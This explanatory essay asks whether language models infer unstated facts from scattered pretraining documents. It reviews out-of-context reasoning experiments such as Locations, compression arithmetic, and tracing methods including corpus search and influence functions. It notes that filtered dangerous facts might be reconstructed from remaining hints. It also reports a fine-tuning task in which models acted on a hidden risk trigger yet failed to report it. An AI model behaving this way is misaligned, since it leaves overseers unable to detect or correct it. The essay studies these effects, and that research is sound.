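# Do Language Models Infer Unstated Facts from Scattered Documents During Pretraining?

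## The question and the fine-tuning experiments behind it

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict text, and text implies more than it states. Suppose no web page gives the position of a certain mountain village, but four pages offer clues. A bus timetable shows that it is fifty minutes from the nearest railway station, a cyclist's blog describes the climb to it from the south, a newspaper lists it among the places that lost power in a certain storm, and a wedding photographer charges customers there the rate for trips of under 60 kilometres from the regional capital. Each page alone leaves a large area open, but someone with a map and all four pages could probably place the village to within a few kilometres. Does a model trained on the same pages, scattered among many millions of others, also learn the village's position, or only the separate facts?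 No experiment has yet settled this for an ordinary training run. The question comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which is smaller and more controlled.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge general corpus from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar text more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for the open model Olmo 3 and less than a hundredth as many, 45 billion, for post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning.

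The corpus consists of documents such as web pages, academic papers and files of program code. The model processes one stretch of text at a time, and only the change in its weights carries over to the next. Any connection between the timetable and the photographer's price list must therefore come through the weights.

The village's position is a hidden variable (also called a latent variable), a fact or quantity that affects what many documents say but that none of them states. The four pages are implicit evidence for it, meaning text that makes a fact more likely without stating it.

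### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the question testable in *Connecting the Dots*. They were concerned that if developers cut a dangerous fact out of a training corpus, a model might still infer it from the hints that remain. They called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to aggregate many observations, and out-of-context because none of those observations is in the prompt.

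The definition starts from a hidden state $z$. One function, $\varphi_T$, turns $z$ into training documents $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and another, $\varphi_E$, turns the same $z$ into test questions. The questions must differ in form from the documents, and it must be impossible for a model to do well on them without having learned $z$. For the village, $z$ is a pair of coordinates, $\varphi_T$ is the messy process that leads people to write timetables and price lists, and a test question might ask which river runs through the valley. The difference in form matters because a model trained on fifty distances from the village might predict a fifty-first by interpolation, which would be weak evidence that it could use the position for anything else.

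The term "out-of-context reasoning" has since broadened. Owain Evans, who had the initial idea for the 2024 experiments, now applies it to any case where a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning is absent from the context window, the text available to the model. This definition, from *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), covers mental arithmetic and the chaining of two known facts as well as the inductive case.

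### The Locations experiment

The experiment closest to the village example is called Locations. The researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a named one. One example gives the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 kilometres.

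Every named city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded one, so that no nearby city could reveal the answer. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, so that the figures wouldn't match ones the model had memorised in pretraining, and rounded the result to the nearest 100 kilometres. They paired each coded city with 500 named cities, using both types of question and five phrasings of each. With a few comparisons among the coded cities, this made 5,045 examples per coded city and 25,225 in all. They trained the model on each example once.

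The researchers then asked questions of a kind absent from the training set. When asked which city a code stood for, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time, excluding refusals, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs with fresh codes and phrasings. They also asked it to pick a common local food from five options, with the four wrong dishes taken from nearby countries. GPT-3.5 gave the right dish a 57% probability, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-4 did better on these questions, and its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5.

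Some of the experimental conditions made the task easier. Every training and test example opened with an instruction explaining that a GPS company encodes cities around the world with unique IDs and that the assistant has access to their real names, so the model was told that each code stood for a real city. The team also chose very well-known cities, because fine-tuned GPT-3.5 would answer Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in its training data. Ankara is a national capital with more than five million inhabitants, so the bias towards famous neighbours could be stronger for a small village.

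Four further tasks varied what was hidden:

- In *Coins*, each example reported a single flip of a named coin, and the models learned which way a coin leaned but barely registered whether the bias was 70% or 80%, a distinction that takes at least 122 flips to draw with 90% confidence.
- In *Functions*, each example gave one input and one output of a simple arithmetic function with a random six-letter name, and GPT-3.5 could write many of the 19 functions out in Python, though with odd gaps: about 65% success for x − 1 and none for x + 5.
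- In *Mixture of Functions*, the examples came from two functions with no names at all, and the models picked out the right pair more often than the baseline but still poorly.
- In *Parity Learning*, the model had to recover variables worth 0 or 1 from whether sums of them were odd or even, and GPT-3.5 put 80% probability on the correct values on average.

In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans recalls asking alignment researchers beforehand whether such experiments would work, and for most of the results they said no. According to the paper, the ability has high variance and is sensitive to how prompts are worded. Models of the day were also unlikely to show it in safety-relevant situations, the paper concludes, because those would require much more complex inferences.

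The outcome also depends on the fine-tuning method. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. When they attached small trainable modules to every layer of the network, the model showed almost none of the ability on either task. When they attached a module to a single well-chosen layer instead, it showed the ability strongly on Functions and more modestly on Locations. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would perform, but they do establish that the effect exists.

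### Three ways to an answer that nobody seems to have written down

If a pretrained model gives the village's position correctly, it may be recalling coordinates that were stated somewhere in the corpus, perhaps on a hiking forum or in a gazetteer in another language. This is always possible, because nobody has read an entire pretraining corpus. Leakage is the accidental presence of information that someone meant to keep out. The codes in Locations rule it out almost completely, because the researchers made them up.

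The model may instead have stored only the separate facts and combined them when someone asked, which is called answer-time inference. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the model has to combine two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, and the question doesn't mention the year that links them. If the model answers at once, Evans presumes that it combines the facts within its forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next token. If it first writes out "Swift was born in 1989", the reasoning is in the context and no longer counts as out-of-context.

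In training-time inference, the conclusion forms as gradient descent updates the weights, which then store it. A single internal estimate of the village's location would make the timetable, the climb and the price list all somewhat easier to predict, and successive updates could build up that estimate even if no document states the location. Evans says only that in some inductive cases part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a more compact way to represent its data.

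A position inferred during training is already available for any later task, including tasks that never mention timetables or distances. If the model instead infers it at answer time, the position exists only when a question calls for it, and only if the model can combine the facts in the computation available.

Treutlein and colleagues argue that in Locations, the models probably learned the cities during fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3.5, without the fine-tuning, up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and asked it the same questions, with no room for written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline. They reason that a model that cannot work out the city when the distances are in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them from memory.

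This seems right, though it isn't conclusive. The fine-tuned model had thousands of examples per city, while the prompt had 200, and the team had made no special effort to get good results from prompting. Going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference, however, which supports the team's case. Evans concedes in the interview that the model could in principle be doing some internal reasoning when it is asked the question. The model could also make some inferences during training and others when questioned. In the food questions, it may well have linked City 50337 to Paris during training, but it can only make the step from Paris to boeuf bourguignon when someone asks about dinner.

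For ordinary pretrained models, it is hard even to tell whether an answer was reasoned out or memorised. Evans writes that "often we do not know for sure", and recommends test questions whose answers are very unlikely to have been memorised. More reliable methods require access to the training corpus or control over it.

### What changes when the corpus is the web

The Locations training set contained only evidence about the five cities, whereas in a pretraining corpus any evidence about a village is scattered among far more unrelated text. At roughly a hundred tokens per example, the Locations data come to about 2.5 million tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is more than two million times as large. About three quarters of that corpus is web text, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), and academic PDFs, code and mathematics make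 up most of the rest. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 83.8 million documents for the academic PDFs alone.

So relevant documents are few and separated by a great deal of unrelated training, and a model may forget one before it sees the next. There is some direct evidence of such forgetting. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of existing open models and mixed in sentences about invented things that belonged to unstated categories. The models learned the categories from next-token prediction alone, but lost them after the sentences stopped and training continued on ordinary text. These sentences had made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens, a far larger share than almost any obscure fact on the web could have.

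Fine-tuning data also label the thing the model has to learn about. "City 50337" appears in every example about that city, spelled the same way, so the model can attach what it learns to that name. The village has a name too, though it may share it with three other villages. Many hidden variables have no name, such as how cautious a newspaper's editor is or whether a trade is dying out. *Mixture of Functions* is the only task without names, and its weak results suggest that the label matters. Even there, the researchers point out, the model could tie what it learned to the distinctive format of the prompts.

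The format also helped because fine-tuning trained the model only on the answers, so in a Locations example nearly all the training signal came from the number of kilometres or the compass direction. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, so the fifty minutes in the timetable supplies only a small part of the signal, alongside stop names, footnotes and holiday schedules.

GPT-3.5 already had information about Paris, including its food and its rough distance from Santiago, before fine-tuning introduced the name City 50337. Wang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning often amounts to adding one nearly constant vector to the model's internal activations. They tentatively suggest that the base model already represents the concept and the training merely steers towards it. If so, the model in Locations attached a new label to an existing concept, which is easier than building the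 concept from scattered evidence.

During pretraining, a model may also have to build the internal representations that a fine-tuned model already has. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks from scratch on geometric relations between coded cities, and the networks formed an internal map without ever receiving a coordinate. However, those relations were their only training data. Pretraining also becomes more like fine-tuning as it goes on, because a model trained on a page about the village late in the process has already learned about mountains, buses and much of the regional geography. Consistent with this, Sobotka and colleagues found that models further along in pretraining usually generalised more strongly along the unstated categories.

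All of this makes pretraining seem like the harder setting, except that its data are more varied. The Locations task gave only distances and directions. The village's pages give unrelated kinds of evidence about its position, so an error in the timetable doesn't affect the evidence from the storm. Treutlein and colleagues say that realistic data could hinder the inference, because they are more heterogeneous and full of irrelevant documents, or could help it, because they are more diverse, but they didn't test either possibility.

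Park gives slight evidence that variety helps. A model could not learn one of the seven geometric tasks, deciding whether two line segments cross, when trained on that task alone, but could learn it when trained on any one of the others as well. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies an example from natural text, the learning of grammar. It notes that language models learn constructions that are rare or even absent in their training data, and looks for the other sentences that make this possible. For each construction it collects the 60,000 most influential sentences, whereas a village probably has about sixty web pages at most.

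## When next-token prediction rewards finding a hidden variable

Sixty pages would be plenty for a person trying to find the village. But pretraining adjusts the weights only to predict the next token better, so the model can learn the village's position only if that improves its predictions. A short calculation shows how much knowing the position would improve them.

### The loss as a length in bits

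The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for the other tokens, take the negative logarithms and average them. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 for "chocolate" adds 1 to the sum, and a probability of 1/8 adds 3.

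When the loss is computed with base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. A compression program that uses the model's predictions can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the sum of its tokens' losses. For this reason, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent.

A compressor could store the village's position once and use it to shorten the timetable, the cyclist's blog and every other page that depends on it. This saves space if the pages together shrink by more bits than the position takes up.

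### One hidden city and twenty documents

Suppose a company has its office in one of 1,000 equally likely cities, and no document says which. Identifying the city takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Suppose also that each document about the company would take 3 fewer bits to encode if the city were known. In the simplest case, each document fits only one city in eight. The first document then leaves 125 candidates, the second about 16 and the third about two, so even an ideal reasoner needs at least four documents. It needs more if the clues overlap, as when two documents both imply a port.

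The code length gives the same threshold. Write $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for the documents, $z$ for a candidate city and $z^*$ for the true one. Then

$$-\log_2 \sum_{z} \frac{1}{1000}\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(d_i\mid z)\;\le\;\log_2 1000\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(d_i\mid z^*).$$

The left side is the number of bits an ideal reasoner needs for all the documents if it starts without knowing the city and updates its beliefs after each one. The last term on the right is the number it would need if it knew the city from the start. The ideal reasoner therefore needs at most 10 extra bits in total, however many documents follow. A reader who never connects the documents needs 3 extra bits for each one, which adds up to 9 after three documents and 12 after four.

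With 20 documents, knowing the city saves 60 bits, or 50 after subtracting the 10 bits needed to specify the city. Averaged over a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 60 bits is $6 \times 10^{-12}$ bits per token. In a fine-tuning set that contains only such documents, as in the Locations experiment, the same knowledge saves 3 bits in every document. If a document has 100 tokens, that is 0.03 bits per token, or five billion times as much.

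### What gradient descent can do with so weak a signal

An average over the corpus doesn't show how the evidence is spread across updates. About 20 pretraining updates contain one relevant document each, and the rest contain nothing about the company. With batches of 4 million tokens, these documents are about 125,000 updates apart on average. A 100-token document also makes up only 1/40,000 of its batch. In fine-tuning, by contrast, every update pushes the model towards the same city.

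The direction of the push is right, at least in a simple case. Imagine that the model already has a score $w_z$ for each city and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_z$ in the usual way, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of the loss on a document $d$ is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_z}\Big[-\ln\sum_{z'}\pi_{z'}\,p(d\mid z')\Big] = \pi_z - p(z\mid d).$$

Gradient descent raises the score of every city that the document made more probable and lowers the rest. Evidence from separate documents can accumulate in these scores even though none of the documents mentions the city by name.

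But the steps are small. The first document raises the probability of each surviving city from 0.001 to 0.008 and lowers the others to zero. With a step size of 1, the gap in score between a surviving city and an eliminated one grows by only 0.008, which changes the odds between them by less than 1%. The exact figure means little because practical optimisers rescale their steps. Still, a procedure of this kind probably needs far more than four documents, and the unrelated updates in between may gradually undo what each document added.

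The calculation also assumed that the model had already learned a list of cities and how each shows up in text. Learning all that for one company would never be worthwhile. However, the same knowledge helps predict millions of documents about other companies, football clubs and train delays, so the model needs only 10 more bits to specify the company's city. This shared structure is the best reason to think that such a small average saving could still be enough.

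Model size matters too. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) analyses an ideal learner with limited capacity, which uses each unit of capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. If a collection of rare facts makes up a small share of a web corpus, the learner does not learn them until either that share or the model's size passes a threshold. The theory deals with stated facts, but a hidden city would compete for the same capacity. In the example, the city saves 6 bits over the whole corpus for each bit stored, whereas an equally simple variable that bears on a million documents saves 300,000. A small model might therefore use all its capacity on more valuable variables, while a larger one might have enough left to store the city.

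Repeated passes over the corpus can both help and hinder a model in inferring the city. A second pass adds no new information about the city, but it gives gradient descent 20 more steps on the same 20 documents. It also rewards memorisation. During a first pass, memorising a press release word for word improves later predictions only if another document copies it. During a second pass, the model sees the press release again, so having memorised it helps. Once a model has memorised all 20 documents, inferring the city no longer reduces its loss on them.

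### Variables that change from one document to the next

Language models are good at inferring one kind of hidden variable, the type of text they are processing, but this isn't evidence about the village. After a few lines, a model can usually identify a text as a recipe or a Portuguese court ruling, and it predicts the rest accordingly. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this kind of inference to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights.

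In their account, each training document has a hidden concept that governs how its text unfolds. To predict the later sentences well, the model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. The same skill works on a prompt:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept}).$$

Xie and colleagues' example prompt gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". Each example makes it more likely that the hidden concept involves people and their nationalities, so "Polish" becomes the best continuation. They proved that, if the concepts differ enough from one another, the error falls to the lowest achievable level as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes a model that already matches the training distribution exactly, so it doesn't cover how gradient descent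 would produce one. They also trained transformers, the usual design for language models, and an older type of network on a small artificial corpus with this structure. Both learned from examples in the prompt, and further tests showed that this ability depended on the hidden concepts.

The village's position is a different sort of variable, because it is the same in every document. Leaving out everything else, the probabilities of a set of documents in the two cases are

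$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{z}p(z)\,p(d_i\mid z) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{z}p(z)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(d_i\mid z).$$

On the left, each document has its own $z$. Knowing that the last page was a recipe doesn't help predict the next one, so the model can discard that inference when the page ends. On the right, all the documents share one $z$, so what the model learns about it from one document can help predict the others, but only if that information is stored in the weights.

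The incentives differ just as much, because working out what kind of text it is reading helps a model predict practically every document in the corpus, while working out the position of one village helps with only a few dozen. A model's success at inferring things from its prompt is therefore weak evidence that it stores conclusions drawn from documents across the corpus.

### Small models that infer more than the loss requires

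Code length describes what an ideal learner would do. In experiments on small networks, gradient descent sometimes finds a hidden variable even when the training loss does not particularly reward doing so.

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked seven images of handwritten characters from A (highest) to G (lowest). They trained a two-layer transformer to judge which of two images ranked higher, but used only neighbouring pairs, so the training data never compared B with E. A network could have achieved a perfect training score by memorising those pairs.

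The network still answered better than chance on pairs at every distance, and did better on items far apart in the order than on close ones. People and monkeys show the same pattern. In the network's internal activations, the main direction of variation arranged the pairs by how far apart the two items were and which ranked higher. This suggests that the network had learned something like a position on a line for each image. Geerts and colleagues point to earlier work on linear models, where the solution with the smallest weights gives each item a single number, which puts all the items in order without any training on the remaining pairs.

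They then repeated the task with a new random order in every sequence, so the network had to infer the order from the examples in that sequence. This time it learned to find the matching pair and copy its label, and it made no such inference about pairs in the middle of the order. It could make the inference if its training included distant pairs, or if it was first trained on linear regression problems. This fits the Locations results, where fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could identify cities that it could not identify from 200 examples in its prompt. Training on a fixed set of relations seems to favour a shared representation, but supplying them in a prompt may not.

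The experiment's data differ greatly from a web corpus, though. The network trained for 14,000 updates of 128 questions each, or about 150,000 questions on each ordered pair of neighbours, and there was only one ranking to find. The test questions also had the same form as the training questions. The definition of inductive out-of-context reasoning behind Locations requires a new kind of question, so this experiment doesn't meet it.

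### Why gradient descent fills in the gaps

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical account of a related case. The training data include the facts that some people live in Paris and that they speak French, but for Raul they include only that he lives in Paris. The question is whether the model will conclude that Raul speaks French.

The researchers first tested this with invented names on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included every person's city but only one in five people's language. For the rest, the researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability each model gave them, with 0 as the top rank, so a random order would put the right answer at 4.5 on average. For real pairs of city and language, the right answer's average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. The models also learned made-up links,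 such as one between a person's sport and music, with average ranks from 0.17 to 1.28. They had more trouble when the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, and one model did no better than chance. Including both facts for four people per group could be enough for a model to learn a link.

To explain this, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer. Its knowledge can be pictured as a table with a row for each person and a column for each city and language. Raul's row has an entry under Paris and blanks under the languages. Many tables fit the training data perfectly, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on how the model stores the table. If the model stores it as a product of two matrices, as transformers do, gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is low when the rows repeat a few patterns. Filling in French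 for Raul lowers the norm because it makes his row resemble those of the other Parisians. If the model stores the table as one matrix, gradient descent minimises the sum of the squared entries instead, and the blanks stay at zero. Both versions can represent the same tables and both reached zero training loss, but only the two-matrix version inferred the missing facts.

For the first version they proved a lower bound on the margin, the gap in score between the right answer and any wrong one:

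$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\;1\right\}.$$

Here $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people in each group for whom training gives both facts, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number for whom it gives only the first. Margins are scaled to be at least 1 on every training example. When training gives both facts for one person in five, as in the fine-tuning experiment, the bound is 0.5. With one complete example for every 10,000 incomplete ones, the bound is still positive, at 0.01.

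The bound depends on a ratio rather than raw counts, which is encouraging for rare subjects. But the theorem describes the result of training indefinitely on these facts alone. Inferring Raul's language is also easier than inferring the company's city, because one stated fact is enough to determine the language, while the city requires combining several clues. The made-up links suggest that the same bias can also produce false conclusions. If a corpus gives the jobs of only a few residents of a town, and they all happen to be Java programmers, a model may infer that the other residents are too.

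### How varied the evidence has to be

The village's pages are rare, and they also differ in subject and wording. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) tested how such variety affects the learning of facts, using transformers small enough to train on a single graphics card. They invented 100 facts, each a pair of tokens that belong together, and ten templates that generated filler text around them. Each fact appeared in one to nine of the templates. After training, they put the first token of a pair into a template where that fact had never appeared and checked whether the model produced the second.

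The models eventually recalled every fact in familiar templates, though more slowly if the facts had appeared in many templates. In new templates, recall depended on how the templates differed. For some kinds of difference, models that had seen each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it elsewhere, however long they trained. Models trained on more varied templates did learn to, but they needed more training, so an intermediate amount of variety worked best in short training runs. Making either the filler or the facts more complex slowed the learning of both.

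The models that failed had enough capacity to solve the whole task at every level of variety, but gradient descent didn't find the weights that would have done so. When the researchers transplanted the input and output layers of a model trained on varied data into another model, the rest of that network generalised better, even from data with little variety. Something similar may happen in pretraining, where a huge number of other documents shape these layers before the model trains on the documents about the village.

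Both tokens of each fact appeared in the same sequence, so these models had nothing hidden to infer. The results are still relevant to the village, whose sixty pages are varied and repeat very little. High variety made models learn stated facts slowly but allowed them to generalise, and sixty pages may be too few to get past the slow stage of learning.

### Could a constant vector survive in a mixed corpus?

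The fine-tuning experiments may have succeeded partly because their training data was narrow. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds one nearly constant vector to a model's activations. They compared what the fine-tuned layer added at 20 positions in a training example with what it added at 20 positions in a very different text, a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line. Training a single vector directly, instead of the usual fine-tuning modules, also produced out-of-context reasoning.

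A model trained only on questions about Tokyo can become more likely to predict Tokyo in every context without increasing its training loss. On a web corpus, the same bias would worsen predictions in nearly every document. In the worked example, a vector that increased the loss on unrelated text by more than $6 \times 10^{-12}$ bits per token would add more to the total loss than it could remove from the company's 20 documents, and gradient descent would tend to remove the vector. A pretrained model therefore can't store the location of one obscure company as a vector that is present in every context.

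For Locations, however, Wang and colleagues added the directly trained vectors only at the tokens of the code name. A code such as "City 50337" appears nowhere else, so the addition does not harm other text. It works much like a dictionary entry that links a new name to a concept the model already has, and specifying one of 1,000 concepts takes roughly 10 bits. Many different vectors seem to work as the entry, since training runs with different random seeds produced quite different ones. Nothing in the mechanism prevents such an entry from forming in a mixed corpus.

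It is less clear whether gradient descent would confine the vector to the right name by itself, because here the researchers chose the positions. In their ordinary fine-tuning runs, the addition pointed the same way even in the Trafalgar passage, but they compared only directions, so it may have been much weaker there. Repeating Locations with the examples diluted in web text, and measuring the size of the addition on both the examples and the web text, would help to settle this. Sobotka and colleagues got models to learn unstated categories from sentences that made up a few per cent of a mixed corpus, whereas the company's 20 documents make up one token in five billion.

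Variables without a name are even harder to capture. In another task Wang and colleagues studied, fine-tuning on choices between risky and safe options led a model to describe itself as a risk-taker or as cautious. One vector for caution is enough to make the model cautious everywhere. But to capture a cautious newspaper editor, the vector would have to be active only for that newspaper, whose name may not appear in the text. A further task made risky behaviour depend on a trigger in the prompt. The models learned to respond to the trigger almost perfectly but did poorly when asked whether they had one. Ordinary fine-tuning failed in the same way as the single vector, so the result doesn't show that the vector caused the failure.

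### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats per token per year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 nats (0.23 bits) per token per year.

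If the figures are right, the newer models compress this code much better. Part of the gain could come from inferring hidden variables, such as an unwritten convention that runs through many files. But better use of the earlier lines of a file would also lower the loss, as would better memory for stated facts about programming libraries. The average loss can't distinguish between these causes. It also couldn't show whether a model had inferred the company's city, because a year's fall in loss at the newer rate is nearly 40 billion times the reduction from the 20 documents.

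*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, also questions the measurement, noting that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which alters the loss per token. That change came with GPT-4o, well before the bend, so it would not explain the recent fall. The LessWrong user gw gives a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed growth then arrived together with two years of research. If that growth included larger models, the knapsack argument predicts that they would also have room for rarer variables, but the loss figures don't test that prediction.

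Loss is still informative about a model as a whole. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it is a poor guide to whether a model can infer a hidden variable, because models with equal losses can differ in what they infer. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Huang and colleagues compared two networks that both had a training loss of zero, and only one of them could supply the missing facts. It would be more useful to measure the loss on only the tokens that depend on the hidden variable, such as the number of minutes in a new timetable for the village's bus.

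## Telling an inferred answer from one the corpus states

Even if a model predicts the minutes in that new timetable well and gives the village's coordinates to within two kilometres, it may not have inferred the coordinates, because somebody may have published them. Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check. Even an open corpus is hard to search, because the same fact can take many forms. A latitude of 46.5312° N can also be written as 46°31′52″ N. The coordinates might be in a table whose headings are on a different page, in a walking guide in another language, or in synthetic text from another language model that was trained on them.

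### Searching the corpus

The obvious check is to search the corpus for the answer. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts any string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in dictionary order of the text that starts there. All the positions where the village's name begins are therefore next to one another, and the engine only has to find the first and the last to count them. The index takes 7 bytes per token, and the team built it for four open corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. The engine can also retrieve documents that contain several strings at once, such as the village's name and the word "latitude".

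*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a search term. It covers the OLMo models, whose full training data are public and total 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in those documents and keeps the ones made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their words match the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

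In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found documents with the same words. In another, a model solved a competition mathematics problem, and its line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten was also in the training data. The Space Needle match shows that the corpus stated the fact, but the mathematics match shows much less, since a model that could do the calculation would write the same line even without having seen it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output.

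A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming the variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on fragments of more than 15, because each new name interrupted the match. Rewording a sentence interrupts a match in the same way. A string search can therefore prove that a statement is in the corpus but not that it is absent.

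### Influence functions

Another approach is to look for the documents that made the model more likely to give its answer, whatever words they use. The ideal experiment would remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford a training run for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a training document $d$, the score is

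$$I(d) = -\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid q)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta\, \ell(d,\theta),$$

where $\ell(d,\theta)$ is the model's loss on the document. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, together with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks the push in directions that would worsen the model's other predictions and enlarges it in directions that would barely affect them. The first factor converts the resulting change in the weights into a change in the log-probability of the answer. If the score is positive, another copy of the document would make the answer more likely. Researchers usually scale the scores so that a score of 1 means the extra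 copy would multiply the answer's probability by $e$, about 2.7.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the method to large language models. They used four Anthropic models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest network tried before had 300 million. For the biggest model, $H$ would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, so they approximated it heavily by treating the layers as independent and describing each one with much smaller matrices. They also left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and scored only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Computing a gradient for every document would have taken as much computation as pretraining, so they scanned a sample of at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens.

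The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers stop well before that, so Grosse and colleagues replaced $H$ with a related matrix that is always invertible. With this change, the score estimates what would happen if the weights shifted to fit the document while staying close to their present values. A new training run might give a different result.

They found that influence was concentrated, but no single document dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. In the eight cases whose scores they plotted, no sequence reached a score of 1, which suggests that the model learned each answer from many documents. The method could detect memorised text, at least in clear cases. When they tested six famous quotations, the top-scoring sequences always contained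 the quotation.

The top sequences for the smallest model mostly shared words with the question, while those for the largest were often related in theme and had few words in common with it. This is encouraging for finding implicit evidence, which may share little vocabulary with the answer. However, a document had almost no influence if the words related to the answer came before the words related to the question. A price list that gives the 60-kilometre rate before naming the villages it covers might therefore have little influence on the answer to a question that begins with the village's name.

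The researchers also expected influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model's internal representations, because the method only covers small movements around the final weights. This limitation is serious here because a model that first stored separate facts about the village and later replaced them with a single position would have undergone such a reorganisation, though perhaps a small one.

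### Does spread-out influence mean inference?

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare recall with reasoning. For each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they scored 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line through two points, solving simple equations, or doing short arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

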